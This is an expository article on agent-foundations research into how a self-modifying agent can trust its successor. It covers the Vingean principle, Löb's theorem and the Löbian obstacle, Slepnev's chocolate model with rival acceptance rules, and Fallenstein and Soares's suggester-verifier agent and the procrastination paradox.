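# Oracles that answer questions about an agent's own successor

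## Why an agent needs an abstract model of its successor

In agent foundations, a branch of theory that uses logic and probability to study idealised decision-makers, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can also change the rules by which they choose, for example by editing their own source code or by writing a better program and handing the work over to it. The agent that acts after such a change is the *successor*. Before making the change, the present agent has to judge whether the successor will serve the goal, usually without knowing what the successor will do.

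Several constructions approach this problem by giving the agent an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers every question of a fixed kind in one step, including questions that no program can decide. The agent describes its successor in general terms and asks the oracle a question about that description. These constructions come from separate lines of work and have no established name as a group.

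### Rewriting oneself and building another agent

A program that overwrites its own code faces the same decision as a program that installs new code on a second computer and then switches itself off. Each chooses which program acts next, and each needs reasons for that choice before the switch, because it won't be running afterwards to correct a mistake.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this equivalence exact. It describes an agent by its *policy*, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history of actions and observations. The paper uses a simple kind of policy, a table with one definite action for each observation, where the observation includes whatever the agent remembers. A self-modifying action rewrites some lines of the table. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged.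 For example, a robot may solder its own circuits or only pretend to. Suppose we replace the real soldering with the pretence, write the altered lines into the table directly, and repeat until no self-modifying action is left. The resulting table produces the same outward behaviour as the robot that rewired itself. Rewriting oneself is therefore choosing the table that will govern later behaviour, and an agent that builds another agent makes the same kind of choice.

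Even an agent that never changes itself has a successor. Demski and colleagues divide an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision at a single time. The same program an hour from now is then a later agent, and the present one must rely on its choices. People routinely rely on their later selves in this way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step, and trusts a later self to work out the rest.

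### Why simulation is not enough

An agent cannot judge a smarter successor by running its program in every situation that might arise. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the mathematics of AI safety, explains that an agent able to do this would already know all of the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds more capable than their own.

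An agent may be unable to simulate its successor even when both have the same design. Suppose an agent has one second to decide whether to hand over to a copy of itself that will think for a minute about each choice. The agent cannot run the copy to the end in one second. With a full minute, it could do so for one situation, but it would then have done the copy's thinking itself. The number of situations also grows quickly, since one yes-or-no observation per hour gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible histories in a day. The agent can still use simulation to spot-check a few of them.

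People have built and run programs whose behavior they could not fully predict. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. If they could have foreseen each move, they could have played at its level themselves. But they knew how the program searched through the possible continuations of a game, and this gave them good reason to believe that it was playing to win and would do so effectively. They could not infer any particular move or the result of the match from this belief, but they could rule out that the program was searching just as hard for a way to lose.

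Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an agent deciding whether to think for another minute. A chess player that models its own mind would not take the extra minute if it expected to spend it looking for ways to lose, but it cannot know in advance what it will think. He uses the term *Vingean reflection* for all reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict.

### Claims about whatever the successor does

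What the programmers had was an *abstract model* of Deep Blue: a description that states general facts about how a successor chooses without computing its particular choices. Yudkowsky reports a rule for writing such descriptions, which is to mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical expressions "for every" and "there is". "The successor will move its bishop" breaks the rule, because it names an action. A permissible claim has this form:

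> For every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then the successor has checked that *a* is safe.

An agent could establish this claim by reading the successor's code and finding that every action must pass a check before the successor takes it. To show that the actions are safe, the agent also needs a second general claim, that any action that passes the check is safe. This second claim is much harder to prove when the successor checks its actions by the same kind of reasoning that the agent uses.

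Agents that reason with probabilities can also follow the rule. In one of the theorems that Demski and colleagues prove, the agent does not know what each of its actions will be, but it is certain that each will be the one with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The same theorem also shows how easily an abstract model can include knowledge that the agent should not have. The proof needs a further assumption. In simplified form, if the agent would value three moves at 3, 5 and 7 when considering each by name, it must value "whichever move comes out best" at 7 or more before it has worked out which move that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

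Standard decision theory gives little help here because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, for such an agent, "my later actions will be rational" means the same as "I will follow this particular optimal policy, which I can predict now". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates what the assumption leaves out with a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A real reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Similarly, an agent may have its successor's source code and still not know what the successor will do.

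For this reason, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied agents that judge their successors by formal proof in a 2015 paper, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*. They thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but considered formal proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Trust and tiling

Demski and colleagues say that an agent *trusts* a successor when, given the opportunity, the agent does not prefer to modify the successor. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available, so an agent that can change only the colour of its successor's casing will trust almost any successor.

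Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov, shows that an agent can distrust its successor even when the two run the same code and want the same thing. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth an average of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that decides by what it knows at the time will refuse once the coin has landed heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the flip, that agent would gladly rewrite its successor to pay.

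A design *tiles* when its instances approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as one tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones even when the available modifications could remove those properties. A desirable property seldom tiles alone. If an agent stays cautious only because it estimates risks accurately, then accurate estimation has to persist too, or the argument for lasting caution fails. Tiling also does not imply that a design is good, since an agent with a harmful goal may approve a successor that shares it.

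One tiling result follows almost immediately for an agent that selects its whole policy in advance, in a single calculation, and whose payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues prove this but call it unsatisfying. If the agent settles every choice at the start, there is no later decision-maker to trust, and powerful agents cannot feasibly work out all their responses at once. They want results in which the later agent does new thinking of its own.

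An older sense of "trust" comes from work on proofs. According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this research first appeared, trust among agents that share the same axioms comes from a formal proof that whatever a later agent concludes will be true. Such a proof would be an excellent reason not to modify the later agent, so an agent can reach trust as Demski and colleagues define it either through a proof or by weighing probabilities.

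### Formal theories and oracle machines

A *formal theory* consists of an exact language, a list of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, includes the axiom that adding zero to any number leaves it unchanged. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, "7 + 0 = 7" follows from the axiom about zero in one step.

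A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A theory that proves both "7 is even" and "7 is not even" is inconsistent, and by the ordinary rules of logic it proves every sentence, including "every successor is safe". A theory is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. However, a theory whose only axiom is "there is a largest whole number" is consistent, because no contradiction follows from that axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false.

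An agent that acts on proofs needs a sound theory, because one that is merely consistent might prove that a dangerous successor is safe. Yet Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the mathematics and AI safety site Arbital, explains that the agent therefore cannot formally believe that whatever it believes is true. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, makes this problem especially serious when the successor relies on the same theory.

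An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with an oracle added. The machine writes a question on a tape, and the oracle provides the answer in one step. The usual example is an oracle for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. A halting oracle, which is a purely theoretical device, does so by definition.

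A machine with a halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but it cannot do this for all machines that have the same oracle. If it could, someone could design a machine that computes the forecast about itself and does the opposite, running forever if the forecast is "stops" and stopping if the forecast is "runs forever". Any forecast about that machine would be wrong, however much computing time was allowed.

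Oracles are useful for studying successors because an agent judging its successor faces two difficulties at once. It has too little time to work out all the consequences of the successor's code, and it has to reason about reasoning that resembles its own. An oracle removes the time limit for one kind of question, so any remaining difficulty must come from self-reference or from the way the question was put. The successor generally needs access to the oracle as well. If only the present agent had a halting oracle, it could discover any single move of an ordinary chess program by asking whether a test program, written to halt exactly when that move is a bishop move, ever halts. The agent could then predict everything its successor would do, and there would be nothing left to study.

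### What an agent can ask about its successor

An agent can ask an oracle whether its successor is provably safe. The agent writes a general sentence, such as "whatever the successor does, the outcome is acceptable", and the oracle reports whether a given theory proves it. A "yes" is reliable only if the theory is sound. A "no" is harder to interpret, because the successor may be dangerous, or it may be harmless but the theory cannot prove it.

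*How probable is a given action?* The agent gives the oracle a description of the successor and an action, and gets back information about the action's probability. This question is the closest to prediction, but the agent still has only a general description of the successor, and the oracle supplies the details the agent could not compute. If the successor can consult the same oracle about itself, it can act to make any fixed answer wrong, as the contrary machine did above. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by answering at random in such cases.

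*How valuable are the successor's descendants?* A successor may go on to build successors of its own, and the version that performs best may not produce the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this mismatch in coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind grew a tree of modified versions and favoured those that scored highest on programming tests, assuming they would also produce better descendants. Suppose that one version solves 60% of the test problems but none of its descendants gets past 62%, while another solves 50% and has a descendant that reaches 75%. An agent that considers only its immediate successor picks the 60% version and never reaches 75%.

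## Asking an oracle whether the successor is provably safe

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, published a toy model of this question in 2017, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a computer program X chocolate, or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a *loser*, even if the first refusal comes many generations later. Saying yes to chocolate stands for behaving safely.

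A *chain* from X is a finite list of programs, starting with X, in which each program accepts the next. X is therefore a winner if every program in every chain from X takes the chocolate. A program that accepts no successors can win easily, but it is hard to write a winner that also accepts a broad range of good successors, including programs like itself.

Slepnev describes his model as related to an older one by Benja Fallenstein, but simpler. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein studied a game in which an opponent shows the player a program's source code and the player must decide how to respond. Yudkowsky had posed the open problem in a talk, where he asked how an AI could replace itself with a better one that believes as much mathematics as the original.

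### A provability oracle for arithmetic

X has a *provability oracle*, which reports whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence. No ordinary program could do this, because it would solve the halting problem. When a program halts, PA can prove that it halts by listing the steps of its run, and because PA is sound, it never proves this about a program that runs forever.

Logicians can code every program and every proof as a whole number. The claim "PA proves P", which they write □P, then becomes the claim that a number with certain checkable properties exists. PA can therefore express claims about programs that consult the oracle, and it can prove some of them.

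If the oracle answers yes, a proof exists and its steps can be checked within PA, so PA proves that the oracle answers yes. But PA never proves that the oracle answers no to any question. Such a proof would show that PA leaves some sentence unproved. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

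### Löb's theorem

It seems natural for anyone who relies on PA to accept "if PA proves P, then P is true" for every sentence P. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how rarely PA itself can prove this:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA proves □P → P (if PA proves P, then P is true) only when it already proves P. For a false sentence such as "0 = 1", PA cannot prove □P → P, since it would then prove that 0 = 1.

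Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA proves □P → P, and add the negation of P to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that □P is false, meaning that PA does not prove P. But if PA does not prove P, adding the negation of P causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

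*Open technical problem*, a post asking for a more intuitive proof of the theorem, compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a reasoner believes that believing the prophecy would make it come true, the reasoner will believe it.

### Why the obvious rule rejects its own copy

Slepnev begins with some simple winners. All of them say yes to chocolate, and they differ only in the successors they accept:

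- Under the *refusal rule*, X accepts no successor.
- Under the *copy rule*, X accepts Y if Y has exactly the same source code as X.
- Under the *proof rule*, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner.

The refusal rule is too restrictive. The copy rule is too sensitive to details, since X rejects a copy if even one variable has been renamed. The proof rule looks much better. Because PA is sound, every successor the rule accepts is a winner, so a program that follows the rule is a winner too. The rule also accepts programs written in many different ways, including those that follow the refusal rule or the copy rule, since PA can prove that both kinds win.

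But a program X that follows the proof rule rejects an exact copy of itself. Let R be a program that always rejects chocolate.

1. Suppose that X is a winner. Then X does not accept R.
2. By the proof rule, X would accept R if PA proved that R is a winner. So PA does not prove this.
3. An inconsistent theory would prove it, along with everything else. So PA is consistent.

PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if X is a winner, then PA is consistent". If PA also proved that X is a winner, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible. So when someone shows X a copy of itself, the oracle answers no and X rejects the copy.

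This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which prevents an agent that relies on a consistent theory from proving that a successor relying on the same theory is trustworthy. The copy is safe, as anyone who assumes that PA is sound can show in two lines, but PA cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own soundness.

The oracle spares X the search for proofs, but it does not change what PA can prove. X learns at once that no proof exists, whereas a program without the oracle could search forever and never find one. Replacing PA with a stronger theory would not help, since Gödel's theorem applies to that theory too. X can accept a successor that follows the proof rule with a weaker theory, if PA proves that theory trustworthy, but that successor must then choose a successor with a still weaker theory. Hierarchies of theories are one attempt to cope with this decline. In a companion post, *Self-modification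 as a game theory problem*, Slepnev likewise says that successors an agent can fully understand become weaker and weaker.

### Borrowing a trick from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Slepnev argues in the companion post that accepting a successor is a problem of cooperation, because both require an agent to rely on another agent that is as complex as itself and that it cannot fully predict. He concludes that a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also be a theory of stable self-modification, and that neither problem can be much easier than the other. A reader commented that the two problems differ in one way, since a stranger may hand over fake source code, while an agent that builds its own successor knows which code it installed.

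The standard model of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, just as the copy rule accepts such a copy.

A more flexible method uses Löb's theorem. Suppose each program cooperates if PA proves that the other one cooperates. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If PA proves P, then it proves that each program cooperates, so both do. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so both programs cooperate even if their code looks completely different.

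Slepnev first tried to carry this over directly. Under what may be called the *implication rule*, X accepts Y if PA proves the sentence

> F: if X is a winner, then Y is a winner.

For an exact copy of X, F is trivially true and PA proves it. PA also proves F whenever it proves that Y is a winner. The rule therefore seems to get around the Löbian obstacle. Unfortunately, it accepts every other program as well, including R, which refuses chocolate:

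1. Suppose that PA proves F. By the implication rule, X accepts Y.
2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner too, which is exactly what F states.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so PA proves □F → F.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F. So X accepts Y.

The argument holds whatever Y does. X accepts R and is therefore a loser. PA's proof and the oracle's answer are still correct, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. "If X is a winner, then R is a winner" is true because X is not a winner, and X is not a winner because it acted on the proof of that sentence. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the result is disastrous.

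### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev's repair compares how soon X and Y could lose. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, in three if it accepts a program that accepts such a program, and so on. Call a program *safe for n steps* if it cannot lose in n steps or fewer. Under the *step rule*, X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves the sentence

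> G: for every n, if X is safe for n steps, then Y is safe for n steps.

The steps are generations of successors, not steps of computation, so a program that refuses the chocolate loses in one step however long it computes first. This answers a reader's worry that a program could cheat by running X to the end before refusing the chocolate, and so always take longer than X to lose.

The proof that X wins is by induction on the number of steps. X says yes to chocolate, so it is safe for one step. Suppose X is safe for n steps and accepts Y. PA has proved G, and PA is sound, so Y is safe for n steps too. Since this holds for every Y that X accepts, X is safe for n + 1 steps. X is therefore safe for any number of steps, which makes it a winner.

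X accepts its own copy, since G then compares X with itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It rejects R because PA proves that X is safe for one step and that R is not, so PA cannot also prove G if it is consistent.

The argument against the implication rule fails here because it shows Y to be safe for one step fewer than G requires. Suppose again that PA proves G, so that X accepts Y. If X is safe for *n + 1* steps, then Y is safe for *n* steps. But G requires Y to be safe for *n* steps whenever X is safe for *n* steps. PA therefore cannot show in general that a proof of G would make G true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

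X still cannot prove that it is safe. PA proves from X's code that X is safe for one step, but not that it is safe for two. A proof for two steps would have to show that X does not accept R, and hence that the oracle answers no to some question. X accepts its copy because PA can prove that the copy is no worse than X, even though PA cannot prove that either is safe.

The proof that X wins relies on PA being sound, not just consistent. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, because PA cannot refute the extra axiom. Let Y be a program that takes the chocolate, asks an oracle whether PA is consistent, and accepts R if it is. T proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that Y never accepts anyone and is a winner. A program that follows the step rule with T in place of PA will therefore accept Y. But PA is consistent, so Y accepts R, and the program loses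 in three steps.

### Two rules about the successor's own choices

Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, emailed Slepnev an alternative. Under Dai's *subset rule*, X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves both that Y says yes to chocolate and that X would accept every program that Y accepts.

X accepts its copy, since the copy accepts exactly what X accepts. X also wins. In any chain starting from X, X accepts the next program, Y. Since PA is sound, X would also accept whatever Y accepts. The same argument applies at each later step, so X would accept every later program directly, and every program that X accepts takes the chocolate.

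James Payor returned to the chocolate model in 2025 with *Working through a small tiling result*. His current theory, which he does not present as a theorem, is that the proof rule fails because it requires one proof of some fixed length to establish that all later proofs of any length are trustworthy. He would initially require only a proof that whenever a new successor comes along, a safety proof for that successor will exist at that time. He credits the idea to a comment by a user called Giles thirteen years earlier.

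To state the rule, call a program *certifiable* if it says yes to chocolate and PA proves, for each successor that it accepts, that the successor is certifiable. In symbols:

> certifiable(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y: if X accepts Y, then □ certifiable(Y)

Under Payor's rule, X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is certifiable. X therefore accepts its own copy if PA proves that X meets the definition of certifiable. X meets the first requirement because it says yes to chocolate. The other requirement is that if X accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is certifiable. This follows immediately from X's rule for accepting Y, so PA proves it trivially, and X accepts its copy.

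Certifiable programs are winners if PA is sound. In a chain that starts from a certifiable program X, X takes the chocolate and PA proves that the next program is certifiable. By soundness, the next program is certifiable, so it takes the chocolate too. The same argument applies to each later program in the chain.

The converse is false, because a safe program may have successors that PA cannot prove safe, as Payor explains in a footnote. For example, let Z be a program that accepts no successors and takes the chocolate only if the oracle reports that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, Z takes the chocolate. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only Z is therefore a winner. But PA cannot prove that Z takes the chocolate, so the program that accepts Z is not certifiable.

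### Whether the definition has one meaning

The definition of "certifiable" uses the word it defines, which can make a definition ambiguous. Suppose we defined a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only good programs. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only itself could then be called either good or not good without contradicting the definition. To avoid this, Payor first defines "good" through finite chains, as in the definition of a winner above.

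A commenter objected that "certifiable" has a similar defect. Equations of this kind typically have infinitely many solutions, so different agents might settle on different versions of the property. Each agent would trust its exact copies and distrust agents with another version, much like programs that follow the copy rule. Payor replied that his definition refers to itself only inside a claim about what PA proves, and standard methods in logic can construct such a property. This shows that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one.

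The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem shows that all the versions are equivalent. Suppose two properties both satisfy the definition, and let P be the sentence "the two properties apply to exactly the same programs". If PA proves P, then PA proves that a program has the first property exactly when PA proves that it has the second. Whether a program has either property depends only on whether it takes the chocolate and on what PA proves about its successors, so the two properties apply to the same programs and P is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Agents that use different versions will therefore accept one another.

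Dai and Payor arrived at the same rule. A program that follows Payor's rule accepts Y when PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that every successor Y accepts is provably certifiable. A provably certifiable successor is one that the program would accept, so this is Dai's condition. The same argument from Löb's theorem shows that only one set of programs can satisfy this condition, so both rules accept the same programs.

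### What the repaired rules accept

Payor gives an example of a safe program that his rule rejects. Let D be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves the sentence "PA proves that Y is a winner". Since PA is sound, if it proves this sentence, then it also proves that Y is a winner, and so Y is a winner. D is therefore a winner.

For D to be certifiable, PA would have to prove that whenever it proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. This would have to hold for R, the program that refuses chocolate. PA proves that R is a loser, so if it also proved that R is a winner, it would be inconsistent. PA would therefore have to prove "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that it is inconsistent, which is false. So Payor's rule rejects D, and he concludes that the rule does not give an agent any general trust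 in its own theory.

Slepnev's step rule, which is eight years older, does accept D. Suppose X follows the step rule and is safe for at least two steps, and D accepts Y. Consider a test program that accepts no successors and takes the chocolate only if the oracle reports that PA proves Y is a winner. Since D accepts Y, PA proves that the oracle will report this, so PA proves that the test program is a winner. X therefore accepts the test program. Since X is safe for two steps, the test program actually takes the chocolate, so PA does prove that Y is a winner. X therefore accepts Y too, and Y is safe for at least one step fewer than X. Hence D is safe for as many steps as X is. PA can carry out this argument, so X accepts D. The rule lets PA assume that X is safe for n steps, and from this assumption PA can derive some of its own soundness, which it cannot prove unaided.

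Payor also sketches a proof that his rule accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. The proof requires that whenever a program in the chain accepts a successor, PA can prove that the program accepts it. Ordinary programs that search for proofs meet this condition, because PA can verify a successful search. But a program with an oracle can also act on the answer "no", and PA never proves that the oracle gives that answer.

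The program Z, which takes the chocolate only if PA is consistent, is an exception. Let C be a program that takes the chocolate, asks the oracle whether PA is consistent, and accepts Z if it is. C accepts no other program. PA proves that C is a winner: if C accepts Z, then PA is consistent, and so Z takes the chocolate. But Payor's rule accepts C only if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that Z takes the chocolate". This amounts to "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent", which is false by Gödel's theorem. Payor's rule therefore rejects C, although the step rule accepts it.

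Slepnev reported that he had found a program that the step rule accepts and the subset rule rejects, and left readers to find one and to work out whether the two rules accept each other. C is such a program. The step rule also accepts everything that the subset rule accepts. Let P be this statement, and suppose that PA proves P and the subset rule accepts Y. Then PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that the step rule would accept. So PA proves that Y is safe for as many steps as a program that follows the step rule, and the step rule accepts Y. This shows that PA proves □P → P, and hence P by Löb's theorem. A program that follows the step rule will accept one that follows the subset rule, but not the other way round, because a program that follows the step rule accepts C, which the subset rule rejects.

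The table compares how X responds to four possible successors under each rule.

| X accepts Y if … | Exact copy of X | Provable winner | R, which refuses chocolate | D, which seeks a proof that a proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never (refusal rule) | no | no | no | no |
| Y has the same code as X (copy rule) | yes | only if it is a copy | no | no |
| PA proves that Y is a winner (proof rule) | no | yes | no | no |
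| PA proves that if X wins, Y wins (implication rule) | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| PA proves that Y is safe for as many steps as X (step rule) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only what X accepts (subset rule) | yes | yes, with exceptions such as C | no | no |
| PA proves that Y is certifiable (Payor's rule) | yes | yes, with exceptions such as C | no | no |

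### Limits of the chocolate model

Payor calls his result brittle. It works because the successor searches for proofs the same way as the original agent, and he had to design the definition by hand to fit the problem. He would prefer a theory of proof that led naturally to such a rule. He writes on his website that he is working on models of proof in which Löb's theorem does not hold.

The model also leaves out much of what makes self-modification hard. It separates approving a successor from acting in the world, but a real agent's ordinary actions can also affect what succeeds it. The agent's only goal in the model is never to refuse the chocolate. If the goal instead required some generation to complete a task, each generation could approve the next and leave the task to it forever, which is the procrastination paradox.

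A reader of Payor's post asked whether probabilities could replace proofs. An agent might accept a successor if it could prove that each generation was very likely to take the chocolate, given that the one before it had. The risk of failure would have to shrink quickly from one generation to the next. With a 1% risk in every generation, the probability that 100 generations all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the risks add up to at most 2%, so a line of any length has at least a 98% chance of succeeding.

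Payor agreed that a high probability may be the right standard in realistic settings, but asked why an agent should trust the probabilities. The best answer he knew of was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. An agent using it comes to trust its own future estimates in the long run. But he noted that the method guarantees only that serious errors eventually stop, so an agent choosing a successor today may still be making them. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but Armstrong did not prove that such agents would trust their successors.

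## Trusting a successor's proofs when maximising expected utility

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent that, unlike the programs in the chocolate model, seeks high expected utility and treats installing a successor as one of its possible actions.

They started from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that treats an agent as part of its environment. Later versions of the agent are also part of that environment, so the present agent has to work out how they will behave. Many formal models instead assume that later versions will go on choosing the best actions. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the agent can use the same method to assess a complete redesign and a decision to leave its code alone.

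### An adviser whose proofs the agent checks

In the simplified model of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent receives one observation and chooses one action. The action covers both what the agent does in the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and which program it will run afterwards. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observation o. The agent needs only a definition of this number in the language of set theory, so that it can check proofs about it, and never has to calculate it.

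The agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for every observation, and a *suggester*, an intelligent program that looks for something better. The suggester returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the *target theorem*:

> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, the fallback action for o)

A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise, it takes the fallback action. If the fallback is to do nothing and T is sound, even a hostile suggester cannot make the agent do worse in expectation than doing nothing, though it can make the agent miss opportunities.

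A provability oracle is correct by definition, so its "no" means that no proof exists. An error from the suggester is weaker, because the suggester may have missed a proof. But the agent need not trust the suggester's "yes", because it comes with a proof that the agent checks line by line. Using a suggester instead of an oracle also lets the whole design run on an ordinary computer. A valid proof, like an oracle's "yes", is still only as reliable as T.

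### The argument for a successor of the same design

Suppose that action a installs a successor that is also a suggester-verifier agent, with its own fallback policy, its own suggester and a theory T′. The successor will make some observation o′ and act on it. There is also a chance that its program will no longer control the machine, perhaps because someone has tampered with the hardware. The value of installing the successor is the average over these cases:

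> EU(o, a) = P(tampering) × U(tampering) + the sum over o′ of P(o′) × EU′(o′, the successor's action on o′)

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of tampering, which leaves the agent with a utility of 0.2. Without tampering, the successor sees either a red light (60% overall), where its fallback action is worth 0.5, or a blue light (30% overall), where its fallback action is worth 0.4. A successor that always used its fallback would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.44. If the present agent's fallback is worth 0.42, installing the successor looks like a good choice, provided that the successor's suggester doesn't lead it to do something worse than its fallback.

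The present suggester has to prove in T that this will not happen. Fallenstein and Soares set out an argument that amounts to the following:

1. If the successor always took its fallback actions, installing it would be at least as good as the present fallback.
2. For every observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or has a valid proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
3. Whatever T′ proves is true.
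4. So for every observation, the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the present fallback, which is the target theorem.

Step 1 is an assumption about the world, and the numbers above satisfy it. Step 2 is an abstract model of the successor. The present agent can establish it by reading the successor's code, without knowing what the new suggester will propose or which action the successor will take. In the example, the successor might find an action worth 0.7 when the light is red, which would raise the total to 0.56, but the argument requires only that the total cannot fall below 0.44.

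A consistent T cannot prove step 3 when T′ is the same theory as T, which is the Löbian obstacle again. The argument needs step 3 for sentences of the form "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action". By Löb's theorem, if T proved that all provable sentences of this form are true, it would prove the sentence for every action and every observation. T would then also prove that the successor's fallback is the worst policy available.

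The designers of the original agent could use the same argument because they believed T to be sound, but the agent cannot use it when it builds a successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose we let the agent assume step 3 anyway. Its goal is for some version of itself to press a button at any time. At each time step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next time step, with the same code.

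The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that waiting longer is fine. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that some version will press the button in either case, so it may as well wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none presses the button. Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in 2013.

It fits the suggester-verifier design exactly. Let pressing be the fallback action, with a utility of 1. The value of waiting is whatever the same agent achieves at the next step. To justify waiting, the suggester must prove that this value is at least 1. By step 4 of the argument, the successor does at least as well as its fallback, which is worth 1, so the proof succeeds and the agent waits.

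Without step 3, an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this proof, so it falls back on pressing the button, which is the right choice. But the agent must also refuse a successor that differs from it only in having a faster suggester, because justifying that successor requires the same missing step. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle keeps an agent using ZFC from procrastinating, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must be careful not to bring the paradox back.

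*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* is a post that reconstructs the paradox with probabilities. One reader traced the error to an induction with no base case. Each version of the agent depends on the next version's success, and no version is the last. If there were a deadline, the version at the deadline would have to press the button, and the earlier versions could safely rely on it.

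Another reader doubted that the paradox matters, since real agents don't have infinite time and many methods of reasoning give bad answers when agents are assumed to have it. The best reply in the discussion was that a person sees immediately that always waiting will fail. A formal model that doesn't include this hasn't captured how people reason about such cases, which is a reason to be less confident in its other conclusions.

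### Replacing proofs with probabilities

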